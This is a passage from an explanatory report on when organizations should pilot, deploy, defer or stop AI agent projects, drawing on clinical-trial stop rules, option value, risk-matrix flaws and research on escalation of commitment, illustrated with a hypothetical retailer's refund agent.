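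A pilot can also show how much human checking an agent needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave its confidence in its answer, and the researchers sent answers below a confidence cut-off to an assumed human reviewer. They chose the cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

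Two systems had almost the same accuracy by themselves, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%, because the second was better at detecting its own mistakes. At the retailer's volume, the first would need 19,200 more reviews a year, a difference that a pilot measuring only accuracy would not have shown.

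The same study shows why an organization should test its final arrangement on new cases. One system reached 76.2% with very little human review, just above the target, but it did not qualify because its lower confidence limit was 72.5%. Another qualified only by sending every case to a person, so it was not really deployed. The study's main weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time instead of measuring their accuracy. An organization whose reviewers are tired or rushed could need more review or miss the target altogether.

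### The value of waiting

A retailer that can't learn from a pilot whether an agent would be worth its cost may learn by waiting. Suppose connecting the agent to the retailer's old payment system would cost an unrecoverable $200,000, and the agent is equally likely to bring in $500,000 or nothing. The expected benefit is $250,000, so the expected net gain from going ahead now is $50,000.

Now suppose the retailer can wait six months to see how the agent works at a similar company. If the agent works, the retailer spends the $200,000 and makes a net gain of $260,000, which is $40,000 less than it would have gained without the delay. If the agent doesn't work, the retailer spends nothing. With even odds, waiting is worth $130,000 on average, or $80,000 more than going ahead now. Economists call this difference an option value.

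Waiting has this value only if the retailer learns something. To justify the delay, the other company's experience has to point to the right answer about two-thirds of the time. If it did so 80% of the time, waiting would be worth $84,000, which is still more than going ahead would be worth. At 60%, waiting would be worth only $38,000, and going ahead would be better. A board that defers a decision should therefore be able to say what it expects to find out and when.

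The value of waiting also depends on the cost being unrecoverable. If the retailer could rent the agent and cancel for a full refund of its $200,000 if the agent failed, going ahead now would be worth $150,000. When an agent can be tried cheaply on a few reversible tasks, launching a restricted version may be the best way to learn. Waiting may still be worthwhile if the agent might leak payment details, because cancelling the contract would not undo the leak.

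### The cost of a wrongful refusal

Refusing to deploy an agent has drawbacks too, even when these calculations make it look like the safe choice. Suppose the retailer's products vary so much that no fixed rule would work. If the board rejects the drafting agent after reading about a disaster at another company, the retailer gives up $125,000 a year. Customers also wait longer, and staff continue to make their own mistakes.

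Boards may be especially prone to this error with agents. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) observes that benefits accumulate gradually over many successes, while failures are abrupt and hard to reverse. One memorable failure can reduce adoption out of proportion to its likelihood. The worst case deserves attention, because a deleted database does far more harm than a slow refund. But a board that considers only the worst case will reject agents whatever their benefits, and it will seldom apply the same test to the process it already has.

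An organization can also set a target that its own staff could not meet. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, no arrangement could exceed 90%, because that was the assumed success rate of the human reviewers. A hospital that demanded 95% would have rejected all 16 systems, including any that would have made its current process more accurate. The hospital should instead compare each system with its current staff on the same cases.

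The wait for Scout, Duke's tool for searching patients' records, gives some idea of what a refusal can cost. If 1,000 of the clinicians who were waiting each spent ten minutes a day on such searches, the 37.6% time saving from Scout's trial implies that the delay cost them about 63 hours of work a day in total. (The 1,000 clinicians and the ten minutes are invented.)

The delay was probably worthwhile because the review found and fixed four security problems. A permanent refusal would have lost the same hours every day without that benefit. An advantage of refusal is that the organization can usually reconsider it later, but it cannot recover the time already lost, and in medicine the loss may include a diagnosis that came too late.

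### What expected value leaves out

The retailer's calculation includes only the retailer's own costs. Suppose the rare failure also exposes 400,000 customers, who each lose $25 worth of time replacing a card. Including that $10 million in harm lowers the autonomous agent's break-even probability from 4.6% to 1.5%, so at a 3% chance of failure the agent does more harm than good. The calculation should also include benefits to customers. If a faster refund is worth $1 to each customer, the break-even probability rises to 2.9%.

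Companies do pay for some of the harm to outsiders. Courts, regulators and insurers are billing businesses for answers that their chatbots invented, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). But a customer who loses $25 is unlikely to sue, so a company that measures harm by its legal costs will miss many small losses.

A small company may sensibly refuse an agent that a large one should accept, because expected value doesn't account for whether a company can survive a loss. A 3% chance of losing $5 million has the same expected value as a certain loss of $150,000. A retailer with $50 million in reserve can reasonably treat the two as equal, but one with $4 million would go bankrupt if it lost the $5 million. If the chance stays at 3% a year, the chance of at least one such loss in ten years is 26%.

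Some harms should not be weighed against savings, so an organization should first exclude any option that violates people's rights and then compare the rest. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects more claims from customers who write poor English. If it saved enough money, its expected value would still be positive, even though the customers who lost their refunds never agreed to the exchange. Chatrath and colleagues' method has a similar structure. It selects the cheapest arrangement that meets the reliability target and any limit on severe failures, or nothing if no arrangement qualifies.

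A supporter of expected value could point out that prohibitions also harm people, such as customers who wait longer for refunds. That is a reason to keep prohibitions few and specific, but not to accept discrimination in exchange for a large saving.

The comparison is hardest when nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst loss. If the retailer's experts give answers between 1% and 10%, the break-even of 4.6% falls within that range, so the calculation can't show whether to deploy the agent. The retailer can try to limit the damage. If a cap on daily payments and a ban on reading card details reduced the worst loss to $500,000, the break-even would rise to 46%, which is above every expert's estimate, and their disagreement would no longer affect the decision. If the retailer can't limit the damage, it has a good reason not to deploy the agent.

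Nuclear safety relies on similar reasoning. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes how the field uses several independent layers of protection because complex systems can fail in ways that probability estimates do not capture.

### Why subjective risk scores understate risk

Many organizations score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, as in the UK toolkit, instead of estimating a probability or a cost in dollars. Murphy and Matthews argue that these scores tend to understate risk because people are optimistic about their own projects and the first estimate someone mentions influences later ones. Teams also have an incentive to call a risk manageable, since a higher score could delay the launch or require more spending on safeguards. After many small decisions to proceed, a level of risk that once seemed unacceptable can become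 normal.

Murphy and Matthews draw these points from earlier research and present no new data on AI risk scores. Bias can also make a board overestimate the danger, for example after a memorable incident. But sponsors usually supply the first scores, so proposals seem more likely to understate the danger.

The best measurements of this kind of bias come from construction. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. Average cost overruns ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. Rail projects produced on average 34% less benefit than forecast, mostly because they carried fewer passengers than expected. The forecasts overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by about 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. These errors mostly favoured building, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out over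 many projects.

Findings about projects such as dams may not apply to software agents, and the data include only projects that went ahead. Projects with optimistic forecasts are more likely to win approval, so the sample may exaggerate the bias in proposals generally. It also can't show how often a pessimistic forecast stopped a good project. Still, even a small correction would matter to the retailer. If the autonomous agent's costs ran over by 24%, its value at a 3% chance of failure would fall from $80,000 to $20,000.

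Scoring adds errors of its own. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 problems with risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine likelihood and impact. The main one is that scores from 1 to 5 only put risks in order. A 4 is worse than a 2, but it needn't be twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. In one example, a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour gets a lower rating than a leak of ten pounds once a week, even though the smaller leak releases 52.5 pounds a week.

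The UK toolkit's scores can reverse the order of two risks in the same way. They can also hide what matters most to the retailer, which is whether the chance of disaster is above or below the break-even of 4.6%, because the lowest category covers any likelihood below 5%. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster would get the same score as one with a 4.9% chance, although on these figures the first is worth $225,000 a year and the second loses $15,000.

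*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices were not always better than plain text. People understood the matrices better when the labels showed how quickly the categories increased, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 when each step was five times the last. Even with these labels, the retailer's 0.1% and 4.9% would still share a category.

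Murphy and Matthews propose replacing general impressions with 64 observable factors. A team scoring the likelihood of bias, for example, would check whether anyone has tested for it and how often similar incidents have occurred. This should make a score easier to challenge, but Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework.

The suggested formula also has a serious flaw. It multiplies likelihood by impact and then by (1 − control effectiveness/5), with each item rated from 1 to 5. If a team gives its safeguards the top rating, the risk score is zero, however severe the possible harm. The retailer's sponsors could therefore reduce the score for a $5 million failure to zero by rating their own controls a 5. A safer method would be to state the failure's cost in dollars, give its probability as a range, and have someone outside the project estimate how well the controls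 work.

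## Stop rules in drug development and how far they transfer

Drug companies stop developing most of the drugs they test in people, and many decide before a trial which results will end the project. Some use a rule with two thresholds that also works for an agent's test results. But drug development has features that most agent projects lack, such as a regulator and a product that stays the same.

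### From the laboratory to approval

In preclinical work, researchers test a drug candidate on cells and animals. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the three phases of trials in people that follow if the candidate does well enough. In Phase I, researchers generally give rising doses to a few healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety. Phase II is a small trial in patients with the disease, to look for an effect and find the right dose. Phase III tests the chosen dose in a larger group of patients. The company then applies to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, for permission to sell the drug.

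The company can stop after any phase, or partway through a trial if interim results are discouraging, without anyone's permission. Continuing typically requires approval from ethics boards and health authorities as well as the company's own decision to go on (Abt, 2025, *Decision Making in Early Clinical Drug Development*).

The data company Citeline published success rates for 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023 in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024). The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidates entering Phase I.

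| Stage | Share that passes | Stopped at this stage | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 527 | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 341 | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 59 | 73 |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 6 | 67 |

The overall chance of getting from Phase I to approval is 6.7%, so 933 of every 1,000 candidates stop along the way. Only 6 of those 933 reach the regulator's final review. Companies drop nearly all the others themselves, though often because they expect the regulator to reject them.

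The overall rate depends on what counts as a candidate. Citeline counts each combination of a drug and a disease separately, so a drug tried in three diseases and approved for one counts as one success in three. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts each drug once, and only its first approval. It found an average success rate of 14.3% at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, with a range from 8% to 23%. IQVIA, another data company, put its composite rate at 10.8% for 2023. Industry-wide success rates were the same in 2025 as the year before, according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report* (Roland, 2026).

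Stopping is also not new in drug development. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed published figures and found that between 80% and 91% of drug candidates entering trials since the 1960s had failed. They attribute 77% of failures to biological reasons, such as poor safety or too little effect. Some of these researchers work for groups that oppose animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict these failures badly, but the overall failure rate agrees with other sources.

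Companies also drop drugs for reasons unrelated to biology. Epistemic AI (2026), which sells AI tools for drug development, analysed 3,180 Phase II and III trials that companies ended early between 2013 and 2023. The rate of early termination rose from 11% to 22%, and business reasons, such as mergers and changed priorities, became the most common cause. This is consistent with the 77%, because a trial that runs to its planned end and finds no effect counts as a biological failure but not as an early termination. Some of the drugs dropped for business reasons might have worked, in which case dropping them was a wrongful refusal for the patients they would have helped.

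### The target product profile and the two thresholds

Before a drug's trials, a company writes a target product profile, which lists what the drug must achieve to be worth developing. It covers the disease and the drug's effect and safety, usually compared with the current treatment. Frewer (2018), in *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development*, gives an example from AstraZeneca, where he was a statistician. Patients on the standard treatment for a cancer go a median of 10 months before the disease gets worse. The profile sets a minimum of 12 months for the new drug and a main goal of 14.6 months.

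The minimum and the goal become the two thresholds of a decision rule. The minimum, called the lower value, is the performance below which a drug is not worth having, and the goal, called the target value, is the performance the company hopes for. *Model‐based Drug Development* (Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues, 2007) introduced the approach, and *Decision‐making in early clinical drug development* (Frewer, Mitchell and colleagues, 2016) developed it into the form that AstraZeneca uses.

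The rule has three possible results:

- **Go** if the drug has at least an 80% chance of beating the lower value and at least a 10% chance of beating the target.
- **Stop** if it has less than a 10% chance of beating the target.
- **Undecided** (the papers call this "consider") in all other cases.

A more traditional rule is to continue if the result is statistically significant, meaning it would be unlikely if the drug had no effect. *Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues, 2022) criticizes this rule because a drug can pass with an effect too small to matter to patients. In a large enough trial, even a trivial improvement becomes significant. To use the two thresholds, the company must say in advance how large an effect it needs.

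Suppose a drug reduces patients' scores on a symptom scale, and the company sets a lower value of 2 points and a target of 5. The trial's standard error, which measures how far its estimate is likely to fall from the true effect, is 2 points. If the company has no other information about the drug, the chance that the true effect exceeds a value *v* is Φ((estimate − *v*)/2), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the estimate is 4, the true effect has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower value, from Φ(1), and a 31% chance of exceeding the target, from Φ(−0.5).

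| Estimated effect | Chance of beating 2 | Chance of beating 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 31% | Go |
| 3 | 69% | 16% | Undecided |
| 2 | 50% | 7% | Stop |

The company can turn these chances into limits before the trial begins. It goes ahead if the estimate is above about 3.7 and stops if it is below about 2.4. In the last row, the drug has an even chance of being worth having, but the company stops because the drug is so unlikely to reach the target. This makes sense for a company with many other candidates competing for the same money.

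Sponsors need a plan for an undecided result, or they will treat it as a go. At AstraZeneca, a team can specify a second measure to settle the matter, or use data on a competitor's similar drug. The company also considers a trial design unacceptable if it has at least a 30% chance of ending undecided when the drug's true effect equals either threshold. A larger trial reduces that chance but costs more.

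The 80% and 10% are conventions that a company can change. Abellan and colleagues suggest accepting more risk of wrongly continuing when patients have few other treatments, and less when continuing would commit the company to an expensive trial. In their Alzheimer's example, based on a real case, a 70% chance of beating the lower value is enough. With 80 patients in each group, a lower value of 2 points and a target of 3, the team would continue if the estimate exceeded 2.50 and stop if it fell below 1.78.

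The rule can give odd results when a trial is very precise. If the standard error in the first example were 0.5 instead of 2, an estimate of 3 would mean a 98% chance that the drug beats the lower value and almost no chance that it reaches the target. Under AstraZeneca's rule, the company would drop a drug that it was nearly sure was worth having. Abellan and colleagues note that a team could reasonably choose to go ahead in this case, as long as it makes that choice beforehand.

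Companies don't always follow their own rules. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 101 people in the industry. About two-thirds said that teams always or almost always followed rules set before a trial. About a third did not say this, even though just over half of the respondents were statisticians, who tend to favour such rules. The sample was not representative.

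### How often the rule stops a good drug

A company can calculate how often its rule will be wrong before it treats a single patient. It assumes a true effect, then works out how likely each decision is. For the symptom drug with a standard error of 2, the chances are:

| True effect | Go | Undecided | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the target) | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 (the lower value) | 20% | 21% | 59% |
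| 0 (no effect) | 3% | 8% | 89% |

The company would still stop developing one in ten of the drugs that are as good as it hoped, because of bad luck in the trial. It chooses this rate and could lower it by stopping less readily, but it would then spend more on drugs that don't work unless it also ran larger trials.

These errors accumulate over several reviews. If a good drug must pass four separate trials, each with a 10% chance of wrongly stopping it, the company will lose 34% of its good drugs (1 − 0.9⁴). Extra looks at the same trial add less error because the data overlap. In Frewer's cancer example, an early look raised the chance of stopping a good drug from 10% to 15.2%, but it would stop a useless drug early 68.6% of the time. An organization that adds another stage gate for its agents makes a similar trade-off, usually without calculating it.

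A stop rule can also be too strict. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* describes a project team that planned to continue only if at least 8 of 40 patients responded to treatment. A simulation of the whole project, including its later costs and revenue, suggested that this limit was probably too high. A team that considers only the money saved by stopping will always want a stricter limit. The simulation also shows the cost of stopping wrongly, although its result depends on the revenue the team assumed.

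### Whether stopping early pays

According to Epistemic AI, a Phase III trial costs between $50 million and $250 million per drug. If a company takes ten drugs into Phase III at $150 million each, four or five would fail at Citeline's rates, at a cost of about $675 million. An earlier trial that correctly removed one of those failures would save $150 million.

The best-known evidence that companies do better by stopping early is a December 2013 study of 842 molecules at 416 companies. EFPIA's *R&D productivity* (2014), a summary from the European pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports that a high termination rate before and during Phase I correlated most strongly with success. Company size made no difference. Long-serving research leaders and a major site in a scientific centre also seemed to help.

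This is a correlation with several possible explanations. Companies that are good at choosing drugs may also be good at dropping them. A company with plenty of candidates can drop more of them and still have some left to test. Depending on how researchers define success, early stopping can also raise the success rate without producing any more drugs. Suppose two companies each have 100 candidates, of which 10 would work. One tests them all and gets 10 approvals, a success rate of 10%. The other drops 50 after a cheap test, including 2 of the good ones, and gets 8 approvals from the remaining 50, a success rate of 16%. The second company saves a lot of money, but patients get two fewer drugs.

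AstraZeneca's "5R" framework is often cited as a success. Since 2011, the company's teams have had to show that a project has the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. AstraZeneca reported in 2018 that 19% of its candidates got from selection to the end of Phase III in 2012–2016, up from 4% in 2005–2010. Chancellor calls it "no coincidence" that the company has since had a long run of approvals.

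The increase is large, but comparing one company before and after a change can't show what caused it. AstraZeneca adopted the framework after an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely anyway. The company also changed which diseases it worked on, and researchers in general became better at identifying the patients a drug would help. Schuhmacher and colleagues count 17 approvals from AstraZeneca's 129 drugs between 2006 and 2022, or 13.2%, slightly below the average for large companies. This doesn't refute the company's claim, because those years include the bad period and the rate is measured from a later stage of development. But it is a reason not to treat 19% as evidence that AstraZeneca was far ahead of its competitors.

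According to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*, Pfizer's Phase II success rate similarly rose from 19% to 53% after the company began using biological measurements to check early whether a drug was working. This before-and-after comparison also has no control group, so other changes at the company could account for part of the rise.

In 2002 Eli Lilly set up Chorus, a small and largely independent unit that takes a drug candidate from selection to the first evidence in patients that it might work. Chorus hires contractors to run cheap, narrow experiments on the question most likely to end the project. Other teams handle the expensive later trials, so the people who run the early tests have less to gain from a positive answer. Lilly has reported that Chorus works faster and at lower cost than its usual process. However, Lilly did not assign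 drugs to Chorus at random, so the unit may have received easier ones. A cheap trial can also miss an effect that a larger one would have found.

None of these comparisons shows how many good drugs the companies stopped developing. Once a company drops a drug, it rarely pays for the trials that would reveal a mistake. Mistaken decisions not to deploy AI agents are hard to find for the same reason.

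Industry-wide trends are less encouraging. Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies now look for signs of an effect in Phase I and drop drugs without them. If these early stops removed mostly bad drugs, success in Phases II and III should have risen, but both fell. Chancellor suggests other explanations, such as harder diseases and a growing share of cancer drugs, which have a success rate of only 4.7%. Success in the later phases might have fallen further without the early stops.

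Figures from Schuhmacher and colleagues allow another rough check. The researchers suggest that companies running many Phase I trials for each Phase III trial probably test widely and drop failing drugs early. The six companies they name as having high ratios had an average success rate of 13.5%, compared with 14.3% for the five with the lowest ratios, so the high-ratio companies had no visible advantage. The ratio is a crude measure, though, because a successful drug may go through many Phase III trials for different diseases.

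The case for stopping early is strong when the next stage costs far more than the one before and the early test is reasonably accurate, but the evidence that early stopping by itself makes a company more successful is much weaker.

### How agents differ from drugs

A drug company needs outside approval to continue a trial program but not to stop it. For most agents, nobody outside the organization has to approve either decision, so a project can continue just because no one ended it. Drug trial regulators rarely refuse applications. *Tracking a decade of phase I clinical trials in Italy* reports that the authorities refused 16 of 1,051 applications for Phase I trials between 2015 and 2025, or 1.5%. The companies knew the requirements in advance and had reason to drop or fix weak proposals before applying. An organization can copy part of this arrangement by letting an agent's sponsors stop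 the project on their own but requiring someone outside the project to sign off before the agent gets more access. That person would still work for the organization, so the check is weaker than a regulator's.

Drug developers also have outcome measures accepted in their field, such as survival or a standard memory test for Alzheimer's disease, whereas an agent's "task success" means whatever its testers decide. If the refund agent pays the right amount to the wrong card, that would count as a success under a careless definition. The retailer therefore has to write its own definition before the test, and its results will be hard to compare with another company's. Even in medicine, early trials often use a substitute that can be measured sooner than the outcome that matters, and a drug can improve the substitute without helping patients. Similarly, an agent could close more tickets while customers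 keep calling back.

Costs rise much less steeply from stage to stage for most agents than for drugs. A pilot may cost a few thousand dollars. Connecting the agent to the organization's systems can be the largest expense, and sometimes this has to happen before any useful test is possible. Stopping early therefore saves less money, which weakens the case for accepting a 10% risk of stopping a good agent. The harm an agent could do does rise by stage. For example, it can't lose anyone's money while it runs on copies of old requests, but it can once it has a live payment credential. It makes sense for an organization to tighten its thresholds as it gives an agent more access, much as a drug company does before a more expensive trial.

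A cheap pilot is more like a small feasibility trial than a Phase III trial. The protocol for *CognIFied*, a trial in Nigeria of mental skills training for young adults with a first episode of psychosis, sets traffic-light limits for moving to a full trial. The researchers will recommend going ahead if recruitment reaches at least 60%, at least 70% of participants remain after 12 months, and staff deliver at least 80% of the training as written. If recruitment falls below 40% or retention below 50%, they will recommend against a full trial unless they redesign the study. These limits test only whether the study is practical, since the larger trial would test whether the training works. The retailer could set similar limits in its pilot for how many clerks still use the agent after a month and how many of the agent's actions they can trace in the log.

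Drug companies also have other candidates waiting. Frewer describes AstraZeneca's early portfolio as "candidate-rich", so money saved on one drug can go to another. An organization with one proposed agent may have only its current process to fall back on. It should then care mostly about whether the agent beats that process or a simpler alternative, and less about whether the agent reaches an ambitious target.

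The most important difference is that a drug stays the same from one phase to the next, while a vendor can change an agent's model after the test. An organization therefore needs to repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or permissions change. But a failed agent is also easier to fix. A team can give it a better model or a narrower task and test it again the same week, whereas chemists can't repair a failed molecule without making a new drug and starting again.

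Finally, nobody attacks a drug, so the patients in a trial are a reasonable sample of those it will later treat. An agent can be attacked, so the two-threshold rule can be used only to judge how well it does its normal work. Its resistance to attack needs a separate test with its own no-go condition.

### Applying the rule to an agent's task success

The furniture retailer could use the rule to decide whether its refund agent is useful enough to continue. It counts a request as a success if the agent completes it correctly without help from a clerk. It sets the target success rate at 90% and the lower value at 80%, because below 80% clerks would spend too much time finishing the agent's work. The finance department then picks 40 past requests that the developers have not seen.

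Passing a request to a clerk counts as a failure but does no harm, so these thresholds don't mean that the retailer would accept wrong payments on 10% or 20% of requests. Wrong payments need their own, much stricter limit and a larger test.

Because each request either succeeds or fails, the retailer needs a slightly different calculation from the one for the symptom drug. *Adaptive Biomarker‐Based Design for Early Phase Clinical Trials* gives the version for success rates. After *r* successes in *n* cases, the true success rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 + *r* and 0.5 + *n* − *r*. A spreadsheet can calculate the chance that this rate exceeds each threshold.

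| Successes in 40 cases | Chance of beating 80% | Chance of beating 90% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 89% | 28% | Go |
| 34 | 78% | 15% | Undecided |
| 33 | 64% | 7% | Stop |

The retailer can therefore write a short rule: the project continues with 35 or more successes, ends with 33 or fewer, and goes to further testing with 34. If the agent's true success rate were 90%, the project would have a 79% chance of continuing and a 10% chance of ending on this test. If the true rate were 80%, those chances would be 16% and 71%.

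The test is small because the retailer accepts these error rates. Frewer's tables for drug trials give similar sizes. A trial needs at least 16 patients to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 90% if the company can tolerate a large undecided zone, and 35 if it wants none. Adding a case can make a small test worse, because the number of successes must be a whole number. In one of Frewer's examples, going from 15 patients to 16 lowers a good drug's chance of a go decision from 76% to 59.5%. The retailer should check the error rates for the exact number of cases it plans to use.

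Agents are easy to test on many more cases, which makes the rule's odd behaviour with precise results a practical problem. If the agent succeeds in 344 of 400 cases, or 86%, it almost certainly beats the lower value but has only about a 1% chance of beating the target, so AstraZeneca's version of the rule would end the project. That would be a mistake if 80% is enough to make the agent worthwhile and the retailer has no better option. The retailer should write down beforehand that an agent which clearly beats the lower value can continue even if it misses the target. It could still use the target to choose between competing agents.

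Sponsors are also more tempted to repeat a test when it is cheap. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 80%, and its developers make changes after each failed test that don't improve it. Each new test of 40 cases has a 16% chance of producing a go, so the chance of at least one go in five attempts is nearly 60%. A drug company could hardly afford to repeat a trial five times, but the retailer could run five tests in a week. Allowing only two attempts would lower the chance of a lucky pass to about 30%. The retailer could reduce this further by requiring more successes on the second attempt, and it should use new cases each time so that the developers can't tune the agent to the old ones.

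## Why projects go on when they should stop

An organization can keep a project going after the evidence shows it should stop by retesting the agent until it passes. There are many other ways, and most don't require bad intentions. Practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey described five AI systems that had gone ahead against their judgment, but such accounts are too few to show why this happens. The best evidence on the causes comes from drug companies, which have to register their trials, so researchers can compare what a company planned with what it did next.

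### Past investment and personal responsibility

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a project because of what people have already put into it. The psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on it in 1976. Students played an executive dividing research money between parts of a company. Some made the first allocation themselves, while others learned that someone else had made it. Staw then told them the choice had turned out well or badly and asked them to allocate more money. Students who had made the first choice themselves and then received bad news gave the most money to the part of the company chosen first.

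Students with imaginary money may not behave like managers with real budgets, so later researchers looked at real decisions, such as how banks handled problem loans and how basketball teams used their draft picks. But Guenzel and Liu (2024) point out in *Excess Commitment in R&D* that these studies could not rule out other explanations. For example, a coach may keep playing an expensive recruit because of ability shown in training, which the researchers could not observe.

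Guenzel and Liu studied more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that US companies started between 1985 and 2019. Companies file an expected end date when they register a trial, so the researchers could measure how late each one finished. The average delay was nearly a year. Companies dropped 31% of projects rather than take the drug into the next phase, but one standard deviation of extra delay (a typical difference between trials) cut the chance of termination by about 4 percentage points. This is odd, because a delay costs money and is no evidence that a drug works.

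This correlation doesn't prove that the delays caused the companies to continue. A company might tolerate delays because it already believes in the drug. A trial might also run late because researchers are testing extra doses, which could make the drug more valuable. Guenzel and Liu therefore looked for delays that were unrelated to the drug.

The researchers used crowding at trial sites to predict delays. A hospital has only so many nurses, scanners and suitable patients, so when other companies bring in more trials, all the trials there tend to slow down. For each trial, the researchers measured how much busier its locations became between its first and last years, and used the largest increase because a trial can't finish until its slowest site does. An increase of one standard deviation in crowding was associated with a delay of almost four months. The delays that crowding predicted reduced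 terminations by about as much as delays in general did.

The argument works only if crowding affects the company's decision through the delay alone. It would fail if, for example, busy hospitals were better hospitals and produced more convincing results. Guenzel and Liu found no meaningful link between crowding and either 26 measures of hospital quality or outside forecasts of a drug's chance of approval. The result also held when they counted only crowding from trials for other diseases, so a surge of interest in one disease can't easily explain it.

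A trial that runs late for reasons other than crowding gives its sites more time to fill up, so delays may cause some of the crowding rather than result from it. The study also includes only trials that met their goals, so it shows that companies become more attached to a drug after a delay, but not that they ignore failed results.

Personal responsibility seems to matter too. Delay predicted continuation about twice as strongly when the same chief executive led the company at the start and end of the trial phase. This finding is only suggestive, because chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time if there were no real difference. The effect was also stronger when more of the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price, perhaps because investors treat a cancelled drug as a bad sign about the person in charge. The effect was no stronger among younger chief executives,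 who have more of their careers to protect, than among older ones. Guenzel and Liu take this as a hint that people also want to avoid admitting a mistake to themselves.

Company takeovers provide separate evidence. In some mergers the buyer promises a fixed number of its own shares, so a rise in the stock market before the deal closes makes the purchase more expensive by chance. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found that buyers with a fairly high chance increase in cost were 8% to 9% less likely to sell the acquired business later than buyers with a fairly low one. The effect came from the chief executives who had made the purchase.

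Past spending should not count for or against finishing a project. Suppose the furniture retailer has spent $400,000 on its refund agent and needs another $150,000 to finish it. If the finished agent would bring in $100,000, the retailer should stop. If it would bring in $250,000, the retailer should finish it, even though the project as a whole will lose $300,000. A board that cancels in the second case to punish the overspending is wrongly counting past spending against the project.

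Escalation is fairly easy to notice in a meeting, because people start to defend the project by citing what it has already cost. The board could ask whether it would pay $150,000 to finish the same agent if another company gave it the half-built version today. It could also give the decision to someone who did not start the project. The evidence on chief executives supports this, but the effect of delay fell by only about half when a new one took over. A newcomer may also know less about the project, or enjoy cancelling a predecessor's work.

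### Rewards for progress

People also continue weak projects because their employer rewards them for it. The Medicine Maker reports on a 2015 article in which the drug researcher Richard Peck and colleagues asked why companies sometimes begin human trials despite unpromising data. They contrast "progression-seeking", where a team tries to get its drug to the next phase, with "truth-seeking", where it tries to find out whether the drug works. A progression-seeking team runs the trial most likely to succeed, while a truth-seeking team runs the one most likely to reveal a problem. Because most drugs fail, nobody gets much blame for advancing a bad one, and Peck and colleagues note that team members "may be praised for their perseverance".

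Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, found that after drug companies began tying managers' pay to moving projects forward, the managers took more in-house drugs into trials, and those drugs were less promising. The share of companies in their sample that tied managers' pay to research goals, often the number of projects moved to the next phase, rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020.

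The pay schemes did harm in Phase II, where in-house drugs became less likely to succeed relative to drugs licensed from other companies. In Phases I and III, the schemes had no effect or a positive one. Da Rin and colleagues think this is because a team entering Phase II knows much more than its superiors about whether the drug is likely to work, so it can keep quiet about any doubts and collect the bonus.

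Companies may choose to change their pay schemes when research is already going badly. The comparison with licensed drugs helps address this, because general trouble at a company should affect both groups. But companies examine licensed drugs closely before paying for them, so the two groups were somewhat different from the start.

Simester and Zhang's model in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* shows why it is difficult to solve this problem by paying people to stop bad projects. A reward for stopping weakens the reward for success. Suppose the retailer offers the refund agent's manager $20,000 if the agent succeeds, and extra work would raise the chance of success from 40% to 60%. That work is worth $4,000 to the manager on average. If the manager would do it for $3,000, the bonus is large enough to motivate the extra work.

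Now suppose the retailer also pays $10,000 for a well-supported decision to stop. The extra work is then worth only $2,000 to the manager, who would get $10,000 even if the agent failed, and that is not enough reason to do it. The retailer would have to raise the success bonus to at least $25,000, or drop the payment for stopping and accept that some bad agents will continue.

Drug companies have tried to change what they reward. Hal Barron, head of research at GSK, told a conference in November 2018, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." He wanted researchers to drop molecules that weren't going to work. BioSpace's *Getting “Good Kills”* reports that GSK and AstraZeneca were both adjusting their incentives, but gives no results. GSK had already ended more than 30 programmes in mid-2017, so a later improvement in its set of projects would not show that the new incentives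 worked. AstraZeneca's research chief, Mene Pangalos, called his own company's improved success rate "a blip" unless it lasted another five or ten years.

Researchers may also fear losing their jobs if their project ends. The problem is worst when they have no other project to move to. Guedj and Scharfstein found in 2004 that young drug companies were reluctant to abandon their only viable candidate, even though shareholders might have done better if they had. A team hired to build one agent is in a similar position. But Guenzel and Liu found almost the same effect of delay at companies with more than ten drugs, so having other projects does not fully solve the problem.

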